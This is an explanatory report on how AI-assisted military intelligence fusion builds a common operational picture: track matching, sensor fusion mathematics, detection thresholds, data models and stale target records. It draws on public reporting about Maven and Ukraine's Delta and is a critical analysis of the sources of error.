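# AI intelligence fusion and common operational picture systems in recent militaries

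## What is a common operational picture, and what does AI add to it?

A common operational picture is a shared display of where a military believes friendly forces, enemy forces and protected sites are. Officers in a headquarters see it as a map with standard symbols for ships, battalions, radars and airfields. Each symbol is based on a report that something was at that location at a certain time, and its reliability depends on how old the sighting is and what source it came from.

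The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Global Command and Control System Common Operational Picture Reporting Requirements* (2008), the US military's rulebook for an earlier generation of the display, classified data by its delay. Real-time data was delayed only by transmission, near-real-time data was delayed by processing as well, and anything older was non-real-time. Officers were to read a non-real-time symbol as a last reported position, "in the general vicinity", and not as an actual location. The desired maximum age of a position was three minutes for aircraft and, for ordinary land forces, four hours if they were friendly and 24 hours if they were hostile. The display could therefore meet the standard while showing a hostile tank company where it was seen the previous afternoon, even if it had driven all night since.

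As for the source, the useful term is provenance: the record of where an item in the picture came from, when, and through whom. Ukraine's battlefield map system, Delta, keeps that record close at hand. Each object carries a classification, an image and details of its source, so a soldier who doubts it can contact the person who reported it, according to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. (CJADC2 is the Pentagon's aim of connecting the data of all its services and allies.)

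### How reports become symbols

Reports reach the common operational picture in several ways. Sensors send what they detect, friendly units transmit their own positions, intelligence agencies broadcast what they have collected, other databases supply records, and staff type in the contents of written reports. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ranked typing last among these methods because it ties up people and adds delay, but they expected to still need it. A continuing supply of data into the system from a sensor, database, company or ally is called a data feed.

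A track is the record of one object's estimated position over time. Several feeds often report the same object, and fusion combines their reports into one estimate of what is where. Under the 2008 rules, staff or software first match a new report to a track already on the display, then use other data to refine that track. When they match a report incorrectly, the display shows one ship as two, or two ships as one.

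US forces assembled the picture from the bottom up. Local sites matched the reports from their own area and forwarded the result to a combatant command, a headquarters that directs all services' forces in a region or function. Central Command (CENTCOM), for example, covers the Middle East. Another centre then merged the commands' pictures into a global one. The picture a general saw at the top therefore reflected several staffs' choices about how to set filters, merge duplicates and settle conflicts between sources.

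The picture draws fixed sites, such as airfields and barracks, from databases. A target database is the official store of sites that a military has identified as possible targets. A no-strike list is the official list of sites that its forces may not attack, such as schools and hospitals. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute in London, also describes a restricted target list, for sites that forces may strike only under certain conditions. In 2008 US intelligence agencies kept their records of enemy sites and units in the Modernized Integrated Database, and updates could pass to the combatant commands' servers one by one. Corrections could spread quickly this way, but someone had to make them first. A record can give a building's exact location and still be years out of date about what people do there.

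Allies who share such records do not all define "target" the same way. NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, applies the word to areas, structures, objects and people, and the intended effect may be a change in someone's attitudes. The United States entered a reservation and limits the word to an entity or object that performs a function for the threat.

A common operational picture differs from situational awareness, which is a person's understanding of what is going on. The official US definition describes the picture as a "single identical display" whose purpose is to help commands achieve that awareness. Two officers can look at the same display and understand it differently. The Pentagon was already arguing over this in 2003, when Nextgov's *Defense COPs out to UDOP* reported on a plan for a user-defined operational picture. Its advocate, Guthrie, wanted everybody to understand events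 rather than have the same view of them. People would learn to look at different things and then combine their views.

When everyone works from one display, everyone inherits its mistakes and has no other view to check it against. Separate views reduce this risk, but two headquarters may then plan from different maps. The Joint Chiefs' 2008 glossary included both approaches, defining the common operational picture once as an identical display and once as a database that each user filters by area and role.

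### The work before the software

Shared displays are much older than military AI, and for most of their history people filled them in by hand. Trajectory's *Striking a Balance* quotes a trainer of intelligence analysts who learned to draw map overlays in permanent marker on plastic, a job that took hours or days. His students did it on a computer in minutes.

Computers replaced the markers, but people still had to move much of the information themselves. Drone video, radar returns, intercepted signals and documents arrived in incompatible formats. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how an analyst who wanted all of them for one decision might consult several unconnected systems and a stack of printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel and founding director of Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI programme, said in March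 2026 that analysis took about 3 percent of the staff's time. The other 97 percent went "just to get the damn data together". His figures are recollections, not measurements, and he had set out to replace the old way of working. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, similarly said that once an analyst had found something, people had to move each item between eight or nine systems to get to a strike.

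Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, studied how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps changed its firing process with the Maven Smart System (MSS), now the Pentagon's main AI-enabled software for intelligence, targeting and command. Without MSS, she found the process "manual and riddled with inefficiencies", with room for error in collecting data, processing it, matching a weapon to the target, and seeking and granting permission. In exercises with MSS, about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had used more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The units fired at practice targets, so the hundred-to-one ratio may not hold against an enemy who hides, moves and sends out false signals, but even a tenth of that gain would let a headquarters attempt more in a day.

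### What AI adds

AI now does four jobs in these systems. Computer-vision models find and label objects in satellite images and drone video. Matching software identifies which reports concern the same object. Ranking algorithms suggest what a user should look at first, or which aircraft or battery best suits a strike. Language models, which can answer questions and summarise documents, let officers query the data in ordinary language.

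The shortage of people was worst in the first of these jobs. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's images from Maxar's satellites alone. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody watched the recordings. Automatic matching, by contrast, already existed in 2008, when software merged a track if two feeds reported it.

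A detection is an object that software has found and labelled in an image, video or signal. A soldier who reports a tank can answer questions about it, whereas a detection from an image is only a label that a model has attached to a pattern of pixels. In MSS, each detection appears inside a yellow box on the screen, and a human analyst is responsible for checking the label. Objects that the model missed have no box, so this check does not cover them.

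### From detection to strike

Suppose a model marks a long vehicle under some trees. *JP 3-60* (2018), the US doctrine manual for joint targeting, divides what may follow into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

In the find step, staff decide whether to pursue the detection, discard it or enter it on the no-strike list. To fix it, they point more sensors at the spot until they have a precise location and a positive identification based on observed characteristics, such as the vehicle's appearance or electronic emissions. They then track it, and if the sensors lose it, they usually have to fix it again. In the target step, they select a weapon, estimate the damage to civilians and their property, and check the attack against the law of war, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list. Someone with the authority then approves or refuses the attack. If it is approved,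 a unit engages the target, and staff use sensors again to assess the result.

In dynamic targeting, which is used against targets that turn up during operations, formal approval comes in the fourth of the six steps, after others have found, identified and located the target. In deliberate targeting, staff identify and locate the target days or weeks ahead, and the commander approves, amends or rejects a prioritised list before any unit receives its orders. On the day, the six steps serve to confirm those decisions, or sometimes to change or cancel them. Who may approve a strike depends on the target. Tollast and colleagues note that ministers and senior officials keep some very sensitive decisions for themselves, but that in a war with hundreds of strikes a day, most of the authority would have to pass to mid-level or even junior commanders.

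The person who approves a strike relies on work already done by other people and, now, by software. Target vetting checks whether the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate and current. Validation, which begins the target step, checks whether the target fits the commander's guidance and whether the law and the restrictions allow an attack. In *JP 3-60*, validation applies to entities that have already been vetted. If the vehicle under the trees is a milk tanker but the record lists it as a missile launcher, a lawyer can review the strike carefully and still reach a conclusion that would be correct only for a missile launcher. The no-strike check has the same weakness, since it protects only the sites that someone has put on the list.

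Software has combined these steps. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations of MSS, a user selects a detection, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result, all in one interface. The workflow Probasco describes still includes approval by the chain of command. The U.S. Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, an account from the corps' side, reports that the life of a target has fallen from days to minutes. Tollast and colleagues raise the possibility that a drone could investigate a satellite detection and send the coordinates straight to an artillery unit, with no human involved.

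People who study these systems disagree about whether speed weakens the approval. CSIS argues that MSS can speed up decisions without any loss of analytical rigour. Many legal and humanitarian experts reply that less time for a decision means a less thorough review, a case that Tollast and colleagues set out and largely share. The effect depends largely on how a headquarters uses the hours it saves. If Cukor's 97 percent is even roughly right, staff could cut most of the time spent fetching information and still review each target for longer than before, or they could keep reviews short and get through more targets.

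Probasco reports that the Army aims to make 1,000 decisions an hour, each to strike a target or dismiss it. If a cell of 20 people shared the work, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. In the first 24 hours of the February and March 2026 war in Iran, MSS helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase on what was possible before. Planners drew on decades of accumulated data and had presumably settled many of the targets well before the first day, so the strike rate does not show how long anyone spent on a given target. Tollast and colleagues acknowledge that there is little detailed public evidence on whether the checks were sufficient.

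A commander cannot see all of a large war directly and relies instead on a shared map, the common operational picture. An officer who doubts a symbol on the map may find that a second opinion is based on the same feeds. What determines what the picture contains, and can the commander tell when it is wrong?

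## How are many data feeds turned into one map?

The long vehicle under the trees has moved out and is driving along a road at 40 km/h. A drone films it, a radar aircraft detects its movement, and a lookout in a village phones in a report of a missile launcher. To turn these reports into one symbol, software converts them to a common format, aligns them in time and place, and detects objects in the imagery. It then matches each report to a track, combines the matched reports into one estimate, stores the result and draws it on the map.

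### Making the reports comparable

A radar may send its tracks in the manufacturer's own format or in an open standard such as ASTERIX. Cambridge Pixel, a maker of radar software, sells a program that converts these formats into a single one. The program can also filter out irrelevant tracks, so some may be removed before any fusion.

Fusion systems also have to convert confidence levels to a common scale. *Intelligence*, a page in Palantir's public documentation for its defence software, describes an optional confidence score from 1 to 5, and developers must convert every other scale to it. An analyst's "probable" and a vision model's score of 0.83 might both become a 4, even though nobody has tested whether the two are equivalent.

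At 40 km/h the vehicle covers a kilometre in 90 seconds, so a report that old places it a kilometre behind its real position. The usual remedy is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. Its prediction step moves the vehicle forward at its last known speed and widens the uncertainty, because the driver may have turned or braked. Its correction step then moves the prediction towards the new measurement, and moves it further if the measurement is precise. *Treatment of Dependent Information in Multisensor Kalman Filtering and Data Fusion*, by Noack, Sijs and colleagues, explains that late reports need special handling because the standard formulas assume that each measurement arrives on time.

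Software works out the ground position of a vehicle in drone video from the drone's location, the camera's angle and the height of the terrain. If the camera points one degree away from its recorded angle, a vehicle 3 km away appears on the map about 50 m from its true position, and everything else in that video shifts too.

Meanwhile, a computer-vision model marks the vehicle in the video and gives it a label and a score. If the score is below a set threshold, the detection goes no further and does not appear on the display. The lookout's phone call skips this stage because a person has already detected the vehicle.

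### Which vehicle is it?

Software must now decide whether each report concerns a vehicle that already has a track. Distance in metres is a poor guide. A report 200 m further along the road could easily be the same vehicle going slightly faster than predicted, while a report 200 m out in a marsh probably is not. The standard measure, the Mahalanobis distance, therefore counts distance relative to the expected error:

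d² = (z − ẑ)ᵀS⁻¹(z − ẑ)

Here z is the reported position, written as a column of two numbers (east and north), and ẑ is the position predicted from the track. The superscript T turns the column z − ẑ into a row, so the multiplication yields a single number, d², the squared distance. S is a covariance matrix, which describes how widely z − ẑ normally spreads in each direction and how the errors in the two directions are related. S⁻¹ is its inverse, so a wider spread makes d² smaller. *MOTLEE* (2023), a paper on teams of robots that track moving objects, calculates S as HPHᵀ + R. P is the uncertainty of the predicted track, R is the uncertainty of the new measurement, and H converts the track, which may also include speed, into the quantities the sensor measures.

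Suppose the typical error (the standard deviation) of the difference is 200 m along the road and 40 m across it. The report further along the road then has d² = (200/200)² = 1, and the one in the marsh has d² = (200/40)² = 25. The software rejects any match whose d² exceeds a cut-off, called a gate. A common choice is the value that a true match would exceed only 1% of the time, which is about 9.2 for a position in two dimensions. With that gate, the software rejects the report in the marsh and keeps the one on the road as a possible match.

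When several vehicles drive close together, *MOTLEE* uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing of reports and tracks with the lowest total distance. A report may go to its second-nearest track if that lowers the total.

The formula can rank a vague report as closer than a precise one, a flaw that *A Complete Derivation Of The Association Log-Likelihood Distance For Multi-Object Tracking* (2015) illustrates. If a precise report lies 100 m from the prediction and the typical error is 50 m in every direction, d² is 4. A vague report 300 m away, with a typical error of 200 m, has a d² of 2.25, so it counts as closer. The paper derives a corrected distance that penalises a large S, which makes the precise report the closer match.

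If software wrongly rejects a match, it opens a second track for the same vehicle. The commander then counts two launchers instead of one, and after a successful strike the remaining symbol could prompt a second strike. If the software wrongly accepts a match, it merges two vehicles into one track. This makes a force look smaller than it is or, worse, puts a launcher's label on a milk tanker's position.

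The US military defined measures for such errors in the SIAP System Engineering Task Force's *Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP) Attributes Version 2.0* (2003). One is the number of tracks per tracked aircraft, which is ideally 1. Six tracks on five aircraft give 1.2. Others count aircraft without a track, tracks without an aircraft, and changes of track number. Those changes matter because information about an object is stored under its track number. If a launcher and a tanker cross at a junction and their numbers swap, the launcher's history is attached to the tanker. Calculating these scores requires some knowledge of where the aircraft really were. Staff can get that from an exercise, but in a war they can mostly only compare one unit's picture with another's.

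*Enhanced Multi-Target Tracking in Dynamic Environments* (2024) describes networked stations that label each new object with the time of first detection and a serial number. If several stations detect new objects at the same moment, they can give different objects the same label.

According to Palantir's *Observation linking basics*, users can link two tracks that may come from the same aircraft without merging them. Both tracks remain, and the user can remove the link later, whereas merging replaces two records with one.

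On 22 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea after the ship's crew mistook the jet for a Houthi anti-ship missile. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the Navy's investigation, in which several crew members described repeated faults in the system that identifies friendly aircraft. Its returns sometimes did not correlate with the radar tracks that ships share through the CEC network. Link 16, which carries friendly positions, had also dropped out many times, and the people on duty did not know that the identification system was failing.

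In its official summary, the U.S. Navy emphasizes other causes, namely too little joint training, weak backup among the cruiser's crew and poor cohesion in the carrier group. The investigators also concluded that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available. Failed matching was therefore one of several causes, but it was not limited to that ship, since a Navy officer told reporters that the identification fault existed "across the board".

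### Where is it?

Once the reports match, software combines their positions. Suppose the drone's position has a typical error of 100 m and the radar's 50 m. Inverse-variance weighting gives each report a weight proportional to one divided by its squared error. That is 1/10,000 for the drone and 1/2,500 for the radar, so the radar's position counts for 80 percent and the drone's for 20 percent. If the drone places the vehicle 100 m east of the radar's position, the fused position is 20 m east of the radar's.

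The error of the combined position comes from adding the same two fractions. They sum to 1/2,000, and the square root of 2,000 gives an error of about 45 m, which is smaller than the error of either report alone.

This holds only if the two errors are independent. Suppose both positions depend on the same terrain map, and the map accounts for 40 m of the typical error in each. The fused position is then accurate to about 50 m, no better than the radar alone, but the software still reports 45 m. Adding sources widens the gap between the reported and true error. Ten sources with 50 m errors would appear to locate the vehicle to within 16 m, but if all ten share the 40 m map error, the true figure is about 41 m. An officer who relies on the 16 m figure to plan a strike near a house has less margin for error than the figure suggests.

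*On Pooling-Based Track Fusion Strategies* (2024) explains that different sensors' tracks of the same target are never independent, even when the sensors' measurement errors are. For example, if two stations both predict that a vehicle will drive straight on and it turns left, both predictions are wrong in the same direction.

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends checking the claimed errors against the observed differences between reports and predictions. For two-dimensional positions, d², the squared difference scaled by the claimed error, should average about 2 for correct matches. If it stays well above that, the claimed errors are too small. This check would miss a map that shifts every report by the same 40 m, because the reports would still agree with the predictions.

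### One sighting counted twice

The same mistake can affect how the map identifies the vehicle. Suppose analysts know from experience that one in five long vehicles in this area is a launcher, so the prior probability is 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. The drone team then reports a launcher. Such a report is four times as likely if the vehicle is a launcher as if it is not, so Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by four, which makes them even, or a probability of 0.5. A second, independent report of the same quality multiplies the odds by four again, to 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.8.

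If the second report is a copy of the first, it contains no new evidence and the probability should stay at 0.5. Software that mistakes the copy for a new sighting will raise the probability to 0.8, and another copy will raise it to 0.94.

Noack and colleagues show how this can happen in a network where every station works correctly. In military terms, the drone team sends its sighting to a brigade and to an intelligence centre. Each combines it with its own observations and passes a conclusion up to division headquarters. The division receives two reports, perhaps worded differently, and cannot tell that both include the drone team's sighting. The units summarise to send less data, but this removes the information that would show the reports share a source.

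If every report carries a provenance record identifying the sightings behind it, software at division can count the drone team once. Noack and colleagues note that a single centre which receives all the raw measurements can avoid double counting by labelling them, but this creates much more data traffic. The data structure in Palantir's *Report* lets one observation link to many reports, so the brigade's report and the intelligence centre's could both point to the same drone sighting. But the link is optional, and a person or program has to create it, even when a report arrives by phone with no identifier.

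Covariance intersection is for cases where nobody knows what the sources share. Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published it in 1997. It replaces the plain sum of inverse variances with a weighted one:

C⁻¹ = ωC_A⁻¹ + (1 − ω)C_B⁻¹

C_A and C_B are the covariance matrices of the two estimates, C is the covariance matrix of the result, and ω is a number between 0 and 1 that software usually chooses to make the result as precise as possible. Because the two weights add up to one, the result does not become more precise just because the estimates agree. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the example of two estimates that each have a variance of 1. Assuming they are independent would halve the variance, while covariance intersection leaves it at 1. With the drone's 100 m and the radar's 50 m, covariance intersection keeps the 50 m.

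Covariance intersection improves the overall estimate when sources are precise in different directions. Suppose one sensor is accurate to 20 m east–west and 100 m north–south, and another is the reverse. The method gives about 28 m in both directions, compared with about 20 m if the sensors were known to be independent. The result is less precise, but it never understates the average error, however the sources are related, provided that each source's own stated error is not too low. *State Estimation* (2026) calls the estimates pessimistic because the method treats all the data as totally correlated and so wastes any independent information they contain.

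Covariance intersection has an equivalent for probabilities, a geometric average. If the brigade and the intelligence centre have each arrived at 0.5, the average is 0.5. That is correct if both relied on the drone team, and too low if they had separate sightings. The division can tell which case it is in only from provenance records, so covariance intersection is better as a fallback than as a substitute for keeping them. Most headquarters probably know something about which reports share a source, but not everything, and the theory for that case is less settled. Ajgl and Straka (2024), in *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion*, describe fusion with no knowledge of the correlation as mature and fusion with partial knowledge as an active area of research.

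### Fusion inside a neural network

All the methods so far keep the reports separate until a formula combines them. Engineers can instead train a neural network to combine data from several sensors before the network detects any objects. Much of the published testing comes from self-driving cars, where such networks commonly place data from cameras and lidar (a laser rangefinder) on one overhead grid.

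*SB-BEVFusion* (2026) tested detection when a sensor drops out, scoring methods by mean average precision on a scale from 0 to 1. The best method with cameras alone scored 0.35, while a different method was best with lidar alone, at 0.64. The choice of network therefore affects which sensor loss a system can handle. Tests on clean data can hide this, according to *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026), which cites a benchmark of ten kinds of degradation where robustness depended strongly on how the network fused its inputs.

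These figures come from streets, so they cannot predict how a military system would score. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026), a benchmark of ten types of sensor failure, disturbs only one sensor at a time and leaves correlated failures to future work. Those failures matter more in war, where smoke or jamming can degrade several sensors at once. Learned fusion also makes provenance harder to keep, because the network produces one detection and may leave no separate camera and lidar reports to compare afterwards.

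### Deciding what can exist

After fusion, the software stores the vehicle in a database as an object with attributes, such as position and type, and links to other objects, such as its track or unit. A shared data model specifies which kinds of objects, attributes and links can be used. Palantir calls its version an ontology, which its *Core concepts* defines as "a categorization of the world".

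Shared categories let programs work with data from many sources without knowing how each one stores it. In an example from Palantir, a developer can ask where every "Major End Item" in a unit is and get the locations of tanks, Humvees and aircraft together. But someone must choose the categories in advance. According to Palantir's *Observation basics*, administrators must define the form of an observation before the system can take it in, and the system does not index new observations that fit no definition. A sensor could therefore report something real that never reaches the map because nobody had defined a form for it.

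Palantir's published list of defence categories includes units, facilities, equipment types, targets and "collateral concern candidates". It has no separate category for a school, a hospital or a milk tanker, though developers can build more specific types on top of the general ones. The definitions also contain judgements. Palantir's *Targetable Entity* covers a physical asset "with military significance", so whoever files the long vehicle there has already judged it militarily significant, which is supposed to be decided during target vetting.

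Each target must link to exactly one such entity. If three officers propose strikes on the same record, the system can show that they mean the same vehicle. But if an earlier matching error has created two records for that vehicle, each proposal still satisfies the rule and the duplicate remains. Palantir's *Target* lists location and type as the basic properties that every type of target should capture. The list doesn't include the date when someone last checked either property, so a customer who wants that date has to add it.

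Finally, software draws the symbol. Palantir's data model includes symbols from MIL-STD-2525C, the US standard for military map symbols. In Palantir's example, a target record holds a symbol code and links to an entity and a track. An officer who wants to know whether a "launcher" symbol came from two sightings or from one sighting and its copy has to open the record and follow the links, which may be missing if no one made them.

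## What does the picture filter, rank and leave out?

An officer who doubts a launcher symbol on the map can open its record and look for the sightings behind it. But if another launcher in a wood two kilometres away has no symbol, the officer has no record to open. That launcher may have dropped out at any stage between the sensor and the screen, and most such losses look the same on the map.

### Why something is missing

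The picture can leave out an event because no sensor was covering it. Commanders have a limited number of drones and satellites and point them at places that already interest them. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, most US surveillance was aimed at his compound. Data that sensors do collect may also not be kept. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, recounts that when Project Maven's developers wanted data for finding submarines, they discovered that the hard drives on the US Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft were wiped after every mission.

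Even if a drone filmed the wood, the detector may have missed the launcher. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), Ihor Matviyuk, the director of a Ukrainian drone company, estimates that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. He expects it to do better in a massive offensive, when vehicles are in the open.

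A detector may find a launcher but give it a score below the threshold. The user then sees an image with no box, as if the detector had missed the launcher.

A detector is also limited to the labels it has learned. Manson told The Wire China that early in the war in Ukraine, Maven's models could not distinguish tanks that had lost their turrets, so staff could not use the models to assess damage. A map built on such a model could show a wreck as a working tank. *Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026) notes that the label "tank" is often enough for an analyst, but a decision to strike may depend on whether the tank is a T-72 or a T-90. Developers need carefully labelled images to train a model to tell the types apart, and the enemy keeps modifying the tanks. Pierson is a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US government.

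Two officers may see different maps because they have different access. Pierson describes US imagery as split between classification levels, compartments and organisations. Someone must also approve the release of each product to allies, and CSIS calls the usual procedure notoriously slow. Until the approval arrives, an allied officer's map may not show a launcher that an American officer can see. MSS includes a tool that processes release requests and sends releasable material to partners' networks.

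Some information never reaches the system because nobody connected the database that holds it. CENTCOM's version of MSS drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. That count doesn't show how many relevant sources remain unconnected. Before the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, US forces missed a note that the site was a school, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

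An out-of-date entry is harder to recognise as a gap because the map shows something there. If a barracks has become a clinic, the map still shows the barracks but not the clinic.

The table shows how each cause would appear on a display that draws only symbols and boxes.

| Cause | What the user sees | Can the user tell? |
|---|---|---|
| No sensor looked | Empty ground | Only if the display also shows where and when sensors looked |
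| The detector missed it | An image without a box | Only by examining the image |
| The score fell below the threshold | An image without a box | By examining the image, or by lowering the threshold if the software allows it |
| The category does not exist | No box, or a box with the wrong label | Sometimes, by examining the image |
| The user lacks access | Empty ground | Only if the software marks withheld items |
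| The database was never connected | Empty ground | No |
| The entry is out of date | An ordinary symbol | Only if the record includes the date of the last check |

### What a threshold hides

An invented example shows what happens when staff change the threshold. Suppose an area contains 10,000 objects for a detector to check, such as lorries, sheds and tanks, and 100 of them are missile launchers. With a low threshold, the detector finds 80% of the launchers and wrongly marks 2% of the other 9,900 objects. Of the 278 boxes on the map, 80 are correct and 198 are false, and the other 20 launchers are missing.

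Staff who have to check 278 boxes, most of them wrong, will probably want a higher threshold. Suppose that at the higher threshold the system finds 60% of the launchers and wrongly marks 0.2% of everything else. The map now shows about 80 boxes, of which 60 are right. Staff can check them in less than a third of the time, but the map omits 40 launchers instead of 20.

*Recall* is the share of launchers found, and *precision* is the share of boxes that are right. The higher threshold raises precision from 29% to 75% and lowers recall from 80% to 60%. Users notice poor precision immediately, because every false box wastes their time. They notice poor recall only if they learn of a missed launcher another way, perhaps when it fires. User complaints will therefore tend to push the threshold up.

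When Maven's first models reached US forces in Somalia, the software assessed each video frame separately, so its markers flickered on and off. It "was also picking up everything", Manson says in Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. Analysts soon stopped using it. A specialist in drone video then worked alongside them to adjust how it was used, including the shape of the marker. A solid blob could cover a weapon on someone's shoulder that an open box would leave visible. The models eventually detected someone hiding in bushes whom analysts had missed.

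"Accuracy" can mean precision, recall or the share of all objects that the software classifies correctly. The low threshold in the example scores 97.8% on the last measure, and the high one scores 99.4%. A detector that never marked anything as a launcher would score 99%, because 9,900 of the 10,000 objects are not launchers.

Precision also depends on how common the targets are. If the area contained 10 launchers instead of 100, the low threshold would give 8 correct boxes and about 200 false ones. Only 4% of the boxes would be correct, although the detector had not changed. A detector tested on a range full of tanks can therefore seem much more precise than it will be in countryside where tanks are rare.

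The best threshold depends on what happens after a box appears. If analysts check every box, a low threshold mostly takes up more of their time. If a box can lead to a strike within minutes, a false one may get people killed, but so may a missed launcher. Pierson writes that doctrine for handling confidence scores in operations is limited. In the invented example, that leaves whoever configures the software to make a choice affecting 20 launchers.

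A threshold is also useful only if the scores are reliable. If they are, about 90 of every 100 detections with a score of 90% should be correct. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental US Air Force program that estimated its own accuracy at 90% but was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time". *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* explains that the program first received data from a sensor looking at an angle for a single surface-to-surface missile, and then from another sensor looking almost straight down for several missiles. With scores like these, a threshold of 80% could have let most of the errors through. The case shows that high scores can be unreliable on images unlike those used in training, but Simpson's rough figure is for one experimental program after one change of conditions, so it is not an error rate for systems in use.

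### How accurate are the detectors?

Mark Munsell, then a senior NGA official, said in 2023 that Maven's real detection performance was classified. Via Satellite's *Despite Advances in AI Technology, it's Still Not 'Good Enough'* (2023) quotes him saying that commanders expected every identification to be correct and every location accurate to two metres. "We're not there," he added. The public performance figures come from officers' talks, journalists and a Ukrainian minister, and they do not all measure the same thing.

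In October 2021 Colonel Joe O'Callaghan of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps described a test of models and analysts. Precision was 44% for the models alone and about 85% for the analysts alone, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In DOD Experiments, Target Identification Gets Faster, More Accurate With AI*. When the analysts used the models to decide where to look, precision exceeded 95%. The work took about an hour instead of more than five hours and 20 minutes, because the analysts no longer had to search all 700 square kilometres.

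This is good evidence for having people check a detector's suggestions. But if O'Callaghan used "precision" in its technical sense, the figures don't count objects that nobody identified. In the invented area, analysts who checked only the boxes could judge all 278 correctly and reach 100% precision, but still miss 20 launchers.

In the best-known comparison, which Bloomberg reported in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of that reporting, adds that the training data emphasised deserts and that Maven's success rate fell elsewhere. Air Force Times reported that the rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Manson told The Wire China that Maven's developers had struggled to test their models partly because they had no baseline for human performance.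 The 84% may therefore describe only one group of analysts on one set of images.

The comparison also leaves out how many images the analysts and the detector can each examine. Suppose both figures are the share of tanks found, and analysts have time for only a tenth of the images. They would find 8.4% of all the tanks, while a detector that examined every image would find 60%. To find more than the detector, the analysts would have to examine more than 71% of the images. Where the detector's rate falls to 30%, they would need to examine about 36%, and where it falls to 10%, about 12%.

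This arithmetic affects the case for Pierson's main recommendation, that software should search all imagery first and staff should have to justify scanning by hand. The case is strong where detectors work well and images far outnumber analysts. It is much weaker in unfamiliar terrain, and ending most manual scanning would also remove a way to find out what the detector misses.

Human analysts also miss things. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson gives the example of five people who watched drone video all day and still missed a lot. *Point, click, destroy* describes a drone strike that US forces were about to launch when an analyst saw a shepherd walking into view, having taken 40 seconds to notice him. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected the man in less than a second. This is a single recording, chosen because of what happened,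 but faster detection could save a life in such a case.

Terrain has greatly affected how well detection models work. Their success rates fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of dusty ground. In Ukraine the models could not recognise objects in snow, and detection scores fell to between 10 and 30%. The Americans collected more satellite images, including some of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and had companies retrain the models. The scores began to recover, but Manson stresses that this took time. Detection may therefore be worst in a force's first days somewhere new, when commanders most want speed.

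The percentage of objects found also does not show how many false boxes an analyst must clear. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after its deployment in Ukraine. Over the 700 square kilometres in O'Callaghan's example, that rate would give 7,000 false boxes. The rate and the area come from different settings, so the total only indicates the scale, but it helps explain why a user would raise the threshold.

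Manson's 2026 interviews describe progress in recognising vessels at sea but give no percentage. In 2023, Maven's developers began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels. They later showed General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a model that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. Accuracy was still "not where anyone would want it to be", and a drop of spray on a boat's only camera could interrupt tracking. CSIS reports that the productivity of MSS as a whole has improved dramatically since 2024, but productivity can rise even if detection does not improve.

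On 8 October 2025, Ukraine's defence minister, Denys Shmyhal, said that Delta's AI detected "unique" equipment units with 70% accuracy in an average of 2.2 seconds, according to Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare*. "Unique" may mean that the software counts each vehicle once, however many times a drone films it, but Shmyhal's statement does not make this clear. It also gives no false-alarm rate, so the 70% cannot be compared directly with Maven's 60%. The 2.2 seconds covers detection but not the time a person needs to check the result. The developers were still preparing night-time detection, so the figures presumably apply to daylight.

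All these numbers lose value as they age. Pierson warns that models trained on fixed datasets can quickly become obsolete as enemies change their equipment and methods of deception. US approval procedures add to the problem by freezing a model at the approved version.

### Records that grow old

Newer imagery does not automatically update the records displayed over it, so an officer may see a ten-year-old label on a building in an image taken ten minutes ago. In September 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that commanders now see new satellite images within minutes instead of hours, with detections already marked (Defense One, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, 2026).

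A second invented example shows how quickly a target list can go out of date. Suppose 3% of the sites in a database change use each year and nobody updates the entries. The share of correct entries is multiplied by 0.97 each year, so it falls to about 81% after seven years and 74% after ten. If planners took 1,000 targets from the seven-year-old list, about 190 would no longer be what the database said they were.

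Real sites change at different rates. An airfield usually remains an airfield, while an office or warehouse can change hands in a week. Many changes also make little difference to a site's legal status, as when one military unit replaces another. The dangerous entries are for formerly military buildings that civilians now use, and an average rate of change doesn't identify them.

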